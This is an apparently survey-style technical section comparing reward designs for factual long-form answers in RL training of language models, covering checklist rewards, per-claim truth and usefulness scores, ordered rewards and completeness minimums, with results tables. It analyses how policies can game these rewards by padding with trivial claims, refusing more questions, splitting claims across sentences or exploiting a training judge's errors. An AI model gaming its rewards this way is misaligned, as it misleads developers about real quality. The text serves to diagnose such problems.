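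| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 61 → 84 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 |

The training prevented omission, but it almost doubled the number of false or unverifiable claims in Gemma's answers. Long answers were appropriate for the test prompts, which asked for as many details as possible, but biographies also grew, from 27 claims to 52 for Gemma. Huang and Chen didn't measure whether the additional claims were relevant. On a general chat test, GPT-4's rating of Gemma rose from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10, and its ratings of the other two models rose by less than 0.1.

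Some of the growth in supported claims came from the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed with the factuality data. Training Gemma on the general data alone raised F1@100 to 68.9 but lowered precision to 69.9%. These averages imply that supported claims rose from about 51 to 68 with the general data alone, and to about 76 after one round of training on both kinds of data. General preference data often favours longer answers, so it may have contributed much of the added length.

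The general data was still necessary. Without it, the model often repeated itself, and both precision and F1@100 ended below their starting values. This looks more like overfitting than reward hacking, since the repetition didn't raise the measured score. Without the sentence labels, one round of training reached a precision of 73.3% instead of 78.4%.

### A checklist of facts the model can state

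A checklist has an advantage over a target number because it specifies which facts should be in the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built checklists from facts that the model could already produce before training:

1. The pretrained model answers each question eight times, and another model extracts the claims.
2. A language model checks each claim against ten retrieved passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or inconclusive.
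3. The supported claims, without duplicates and less important items, become the checklist. For the 14-billion-parameter model, an average of 38 true claims per question shrank to 11 checklist items.
4. The supported and refuted claims also become training data for a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory whether a claim is true.

During reinforcement learning, another model compares the answer with the checklist. It marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $C$ items are consistent, $X$ are contradicted and $M$ are missing, the two checklist rewards are

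$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{C}{C+X+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{C}{C+X}$$

A third reward, truthfulness, is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all the answer's claims, whether or not they are on the checklist. In the main runs, recall and precision each had a weight of 1/4 and truthfulness had 1/2. The total also included penalties for bad formatting and excessive length, and a small reward for general quality.

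Suppose an answer covers 6 of 11 items correctly, contradicts none and leaves out 5. Attempting one of the missing items adds 0.023 to the reward if the attempt is right and subtracts 0.036 if it is wrong. Leaving aside the truthfulness reward, an attempt raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above 61%. Under plain precision, adding an uncertain claim to an answer with no errors can lower the reward but never raise it. The checklist therefore gives the policy an incentive to include important facts that it will probably get right.

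The reward gives weaker protection against padding. Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.8. Adding ten obvious statements that each score 1 raises the average to 0.87 and the total reward by 0.033, which is more than the gain from satisfying one additional checklist item. The length penalty starts only at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048. During training, the average penalty stayed near zero while responses, including the reasoning, grew from about 100 to 700 tokens.

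Li and colleagues compared several rewards by using each to train the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO. They measured recall against a target of 64 supported claims. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, considering both factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
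| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| Precision | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| Precision and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

Counting claims worked much better here than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, probably because a precision reward falls with each additional false claim, whereas an all-or-nothing reward stops falling after the first. The checklist improved precision over counting by only about 2 to 3 points on these tests, and its recall was only slightly higher. Much of the checklist's benefit over a plain precision reward could therefore come from simply rewarding more content.

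Li and colleagues say that precision rewards consistently reduce recall, but their results support this on only one of the three tests where they measured recall. On LongFact, recall hardly changed, yet the model trained for precision lost about 70% of its comparisons with the starting model. Chen and colleagues saw a similar combination of more supported claims and a lower win rate, so padding may explain part of this result too.

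### Changing the checklist's weight

Li and colleagues also varied the weights, this time training directly from the pretrained model. The weights are in the order recall, precision, truthfulness. Factory-Hard is the set of difficult questions from the previous section.

| Weights | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
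| Before training | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Training on the checklist reward alone raised recall but slightly lowered precision on LongFact, because nothing penalised false claims about matters the checklist didn't cover. Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but the judge usually preferred the untrained model. It also lowered recall on LongWiki, another set of factual questions, from 66.1% to 36.9%, a clear sign that the trained model was leaving out facts.

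The paper describes a steady trade-off in which more weight on truthfulness lowers recall, but on LongFact, recall was highest when the reward included both truthfulness and the checklist. This is probably because recall depends on supported claims, so fewer errors can increase it.

The 94.6% win rate was against a weak opponent, a pretrained model given only ten examples to imitate. A better test started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model. Recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. Win rates were 97.6% on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory-Hard, though some of these wins may still reflect length because the judge considered comprehensiveness.

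One published example shows that padding can persist. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model gave more details about her cases than the untrained one, but fewer about her education. It also listed eight "key aspects" of her career and made general statements, such as that she often speaks at international forums, conferences and universities. Li and colleagues present the longer answer as an improvement in recall, which is only partly right, because the general statements add almost nothing to recall.

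The checklist also omits any fact that the pretrained model didn't state in its eight attempts. If those attempts left out Florey and Chain, the trained model would lose no reward by leaving them out too. The method therefore measures how much of its own knowledge a model uses, not how fully it answers the question.

### Rating each claim for truth and usefulness

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, kept rewards inside the answer. The policy itself breaks its answer into sentences and claims, checks each claim against retrieved documents, and rates how useful it is. These were the values for Qwen2.5-7B:

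| Verdict on truth | $f$ | Usefulness | $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.45 | Answers the question | 1.25 |
| Correct but hedged | +0.35 | Crucial information | 1.0 |
| Unverifiable | −1.0 | Relevant fact | 0.75 |
| Wrong but hedged | −1.5 | Supplementary fact | 0.1 |
| Wrong | −1.7 | Useless or irrelevant | −0.2 |

Each claim earns $f \times |g|$ for truth, so an error in a crucial claim costs more than one in a minor claim. Each sentence also earns a reward for the usefulness of its claims:

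$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g\big)\Big)$$

The method matches the wording of a claim to its sentence and assigns the truth reward to the token where the claim ends. It places the sentence's usefulness reward by the same kind of matching. PPO then trains the model on these rewards, as in the fine-grained experiment of Wu and colleagues.

If we ignore the unverifiable verdict, a claim would need a 79% chance of being correct to be worth including under the truth reward alone. The usefulness reward lowers this threshold to about 40% for a sentence with one crucial claim, because the sentence earns 0.83 for usefulness whether the claim is true or false. A sentence with one useless but true claim loses 0.18 overall, which discourages padding.

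Because of the logarithm, each additional claim in a sentence earns less credit. This discourages listing many facts in one sentence, but it also rewards spreading them over several. Two crucial claims earn 1.32 for usefulness in one sentence and 1.66 in two. Wen and colleagues don't report the number of claims per sentence, so we can't tell whether the policy split claims to gain reward.

The values for hedging look sensible, since hedging raises the expected reward only when the claim has less than a two-thirds chance of being correct. However, the published judging prompt has only three verdicts: correct, vague and wrong. Its example labels "Arthur's Magazine was likely started first" as correct, so under that prompt a true claim gets the same reward with or without a hedge.

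Wen and colleagues trained on questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining facts, and tested on two other sets as well. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the results.

| Model and test | Precision | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 63.4% → 65.1% | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% |
| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 81.3% → 83.0% | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% |
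| Qwen, biographies | 46.7% → 52.3% | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 65.2% → 71.4% | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% |
| Llama, SQuADv2 | 77.7% → 78.6% | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% |
| Llama, biographies | 48.7% → 55.8% | 17.7 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% |

Precision rose in every case, but the number of correct facts fell in five of six. The average for Qwen's biographies may have fallen only because the model refused more questions. If the averages count refusals as zero, the biographies it did write had about 29 correct facts before training and 30 after. Refusals contain no claims to rate, so the usefulness reward doesn't penalise them directly.

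Giving a reward for each claim produced higher average precision than giving one for each sentence or for the whole answer, but the effect on detail differed between the models. When the reward was given per claim instead of per answer, the number of correct facts in Qwen's biographies fell from 20.2 to 17.5, while the number in Llama's rose from 15.9 to 17.3.

The choice of judge had a much larger effect. When a fixed Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's answers during training, Llama's biographies fell from 17.7 correct facts to 6.8. Their precision was 57.1%, slightly higher than the 55.8% when Llama judged itself. Choosing a judge by precision alone would therefore favor the external one and lose most of the detail. But a model that judges itself can approve its own errors, a risk that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

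### What to do with inconclusive evidence

These methods treat missing evidence differently. With its truth values for Qwen, Wen and colleagues' method penalizes an unverifiable claim about 60% as much as a wrong one. For Llama, the values are −1.8 for an unverifiable claim and −2.2 for a wrong one, so the penalties are nearly the same. Li and colleagues leave inconclusive claims out of the truthfulness model's training data, which removed almost a third of the claims from one of the three training sets for their 14-billion-parameter model.

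*Only Say What You Know* describes a binary reward that instead penalises only answers that contradict the evidence. Far more answers can pass this test than one that requires every claim to be supported. Song and colleagues had people check a sample of claims, of which about 55% were supported and under 3% were contradicted. If verdicts were independent, an answer with 14 such claims would have almost no chance of being fully supported, but about a 65% chance of containing no contradiction.

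But the search would need to cover the subject well, or false claims would pass as easily as obscure true ones. A binary reward based on contradictions also doesn't encourage complete answers, since an empty answer contradicts nothing.

### Putting the rewards in order

The usual alternative to designing a new score is to adjust the weights of the existing ones, as Wu and colleagues did with their grid search. *ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the rewards in sequence. A general reward model, UltraRM-13B, first scores an answer's overall quality. The method adds the factuality reward only if that score passes a threshold, set so that about 30% of the starting policy's sampled answers passed.

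Factuality is meant to refine good answers, not make up for bad ones, so an answer full of copied background earns the factuality reward only if the overall judge already rates it highly. This protection fails if the judge favors long answers, because padded answers would then earn the reward too.

Lai and colleagues tested this on QA-Feedback with Wu and colleagues' starting policy and reward models. To choose which rewards to include, they compared pairs of answers and counted how often each reward ranked them differently from the overall score. The factuality reward did so least often. They dropped the relevance, completeness and length rewards and relied on the overall score to cover these qualities.

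| Rewards | Overall score | Sentences passed as factual | Length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality only | 0.608 | 73.6% | 87.8 |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 75.2% | 116.8 |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 73.8% | 98.5 |
| Factuality after the threshold | 0.617 | 75.2% | 97.6 |

The second row shows a run with factuality as the only reward, which Wu and colleagues' ablation did not include. This run produced the longest answers, which supports the earlier explanation that a factuality reward encourages the policy to copy when it has source passages.

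Putting the rewards in order gave the best overall score and tied for the best factuality, at 75.2%. That is barely higher than the 74.9% that Wu and colleagues reported for the starting policy, and well below the 81.6% they reported after training with their three rewards. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the ordered rewards beat the weighted sum 54% of the time, but with a spread of about 6 points across three runs, so the advantage could easily be chance.

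The design also has a weakness that didn't show up in these short answers. Lai and colleagues transform the factuality rewards to make them all positive, so that passing the threshold always increases the reward. As a result, even a sentence that fails the factuality check earns a small reward. Once an answer has passed the threshold, adding any sentence raises this part of the reward, as long as the overall score doesn't fall too far.

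### A minimum level instead of a weight

Constrained RLHF offers another way to avoid fixed weights. It sets a minimum for one quality and maximises another. With $F$ for factuality, $C$ for completeness and $c_{\min}$ for the minimum, the policy maximises

$$F + \lambda\,(C - c_{\min})$$

Unlike an ordinary weight, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes during training. It rises while average completeness is below the minimum and falls towards zero once completeness is above it.

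Two invented questions show the difference. Each has two possible answers, and the minimum is 70% completeness.

| | Factuality | Completeness | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First question, short answer | 0.98 | 0.40 | **1.10** | 1.18 |
| First question, fuller answer | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.06 | **1.20** |
| Second question, short answer | 0.95 | 0.70 | **1.16** | 1.30 |
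| Second question, fuller answer | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.12 | **1.32** |

At a weight of 0.3, the policy omits most of the first answer. A weight of 0.5 fixes that but leads to more errors on the second question, where the short answer was already complete enough. Requiring a minimum level of completeness for each question would select the fuller answer to the first and the short answer to the second. It also stops rewarding completeness once an answer reaches the minimum, which reduces the incentive to pad.

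The minimum usually applies to the average over many questions. The policy could then meet it by giving very complete answers to easy questions and leaving out most of the difficult ones, so developers would need to check completeness separately for each kind of question.

The minimum also has to match what the model knows. If a model answering from memory knows only half of the required points, a 70% minimum pushes it to guess at others. A better minimum would cover only points that the starting model usually gets right when asked directly, or that a supplied document contains. The model can still reach the minimum by exploiting errors in the completeness measure. These are predictions from the formula, and none of the experiments in this section trained a model with a minimum for completeness.

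| Remedy | Main problem addressed | What it achieved | Remaining or new problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of claims to the untrained model's | Omission | More claims | Lowest accuracy of the options |
| Comparison of informativeness | Omission | No meaningful increase in claims | Answers stayed short |
| Labels based on F1@100, plus sentence labels | Omission | More supported claims and higher precision | More unsupported claims for two of three models |
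| Checklist plus truthfulness | Omission and false claims | Higher recall and precision | General statements outside the checklist |
| Truth and usefulness of each claim | False claims, omission and padding | Higher precision in all six tests | Fewer correct facts in five tests, and more refusals for Qwen |
| Penalty only for contradictions | Omission of obscure facts | Predicted: less pressure to omit | False claims that the search can't refute |
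| Factuality after a quality threshold | Conflict between rewards | Slightly higher overall score | Little gain in factuality |
| Minimum completeness | Omission and padding | Predicted: extra detail stops earning reward | Guessing if the minimum is too high |

### What to measure during training

Developers should track precision, the number of supported claims, the refusal rate and the win rate together during training, and have a judge that wasn't used for the rewards score the same answers. Calculating the number of supported claims both with and without refusals helps distinguish a model that says less in each answer from one that answers fewer questions.

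Certain combinations suggest a specific problem:

- If precision rises while supported claims fall in the questions that the model still answers, it is probably omitting true content. Coverage of a checklist would show whether that content mattered.
- If supported claims per question fall but the number per answered question stays the same, refusals are the likely cause.
- If precision and supported claims hold steady or rise while the win rate falls, padding is a likely explanation, though poor style could have the same effect. Someone should read the added claims.
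- If scores rise under the training judge but not under the independent one, the policy may be exploiting the training judge's errors.

Detecting fragmentation requires counting claims per sentence and words per segment, because a policy can split or hedge its sentences without changing the other measurements much. Since some judges prefer longer answers, comparing answers of similar length, or reporting a length-adjusted win rate alongside the ordinary one, would make it easier to tell useful detail from padding.
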